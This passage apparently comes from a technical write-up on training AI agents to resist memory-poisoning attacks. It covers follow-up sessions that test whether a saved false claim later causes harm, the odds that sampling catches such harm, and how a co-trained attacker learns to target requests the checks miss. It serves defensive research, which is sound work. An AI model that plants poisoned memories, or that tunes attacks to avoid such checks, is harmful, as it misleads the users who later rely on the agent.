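Follow-up tasks test the effect of what the agent saved. The software clears the conversation, keeps the memory and files, and gives the agent a new harmless request. Three follow-ups for each of eight runs would add 24 sessions. The method can find a problem only if a request triggers it. If a poisoned entry affects 5% of requests, five randomly chosen follow-ups have about a 23% chance of including one of them, and reaching a 90% chance would take 45 follow-ups. Since the software knows the attacker's goal, it can choose requests likely to trigger the harm. But in co-training, the attacker would learn to target those requests,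 and the defender would rarely practise against memories aimed at other requests.

Developers could combine the last two methods by running follow-ups only when the inspection finds a suspicious change. In the earlier example of a persistent attack, three of eight runs saved a false claim, four finished cleanly, and one ran out of turns while checking the claim. Following up only on the three runs that saved the claim would take 9 sessions instead of 24.

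Without follow-ups, the careful run's advantage is −0.875 and each of the other seven runs gets +0.125, before dividing by the standard deviation. If the follow-ups reveal harm from all three runs that saved the claim, and each of those runs loses 2 points, the mean reward falls to 0.125. Those three runs then get −1.125, the four clean runs get +0.875, and the careful run gets −0.125.
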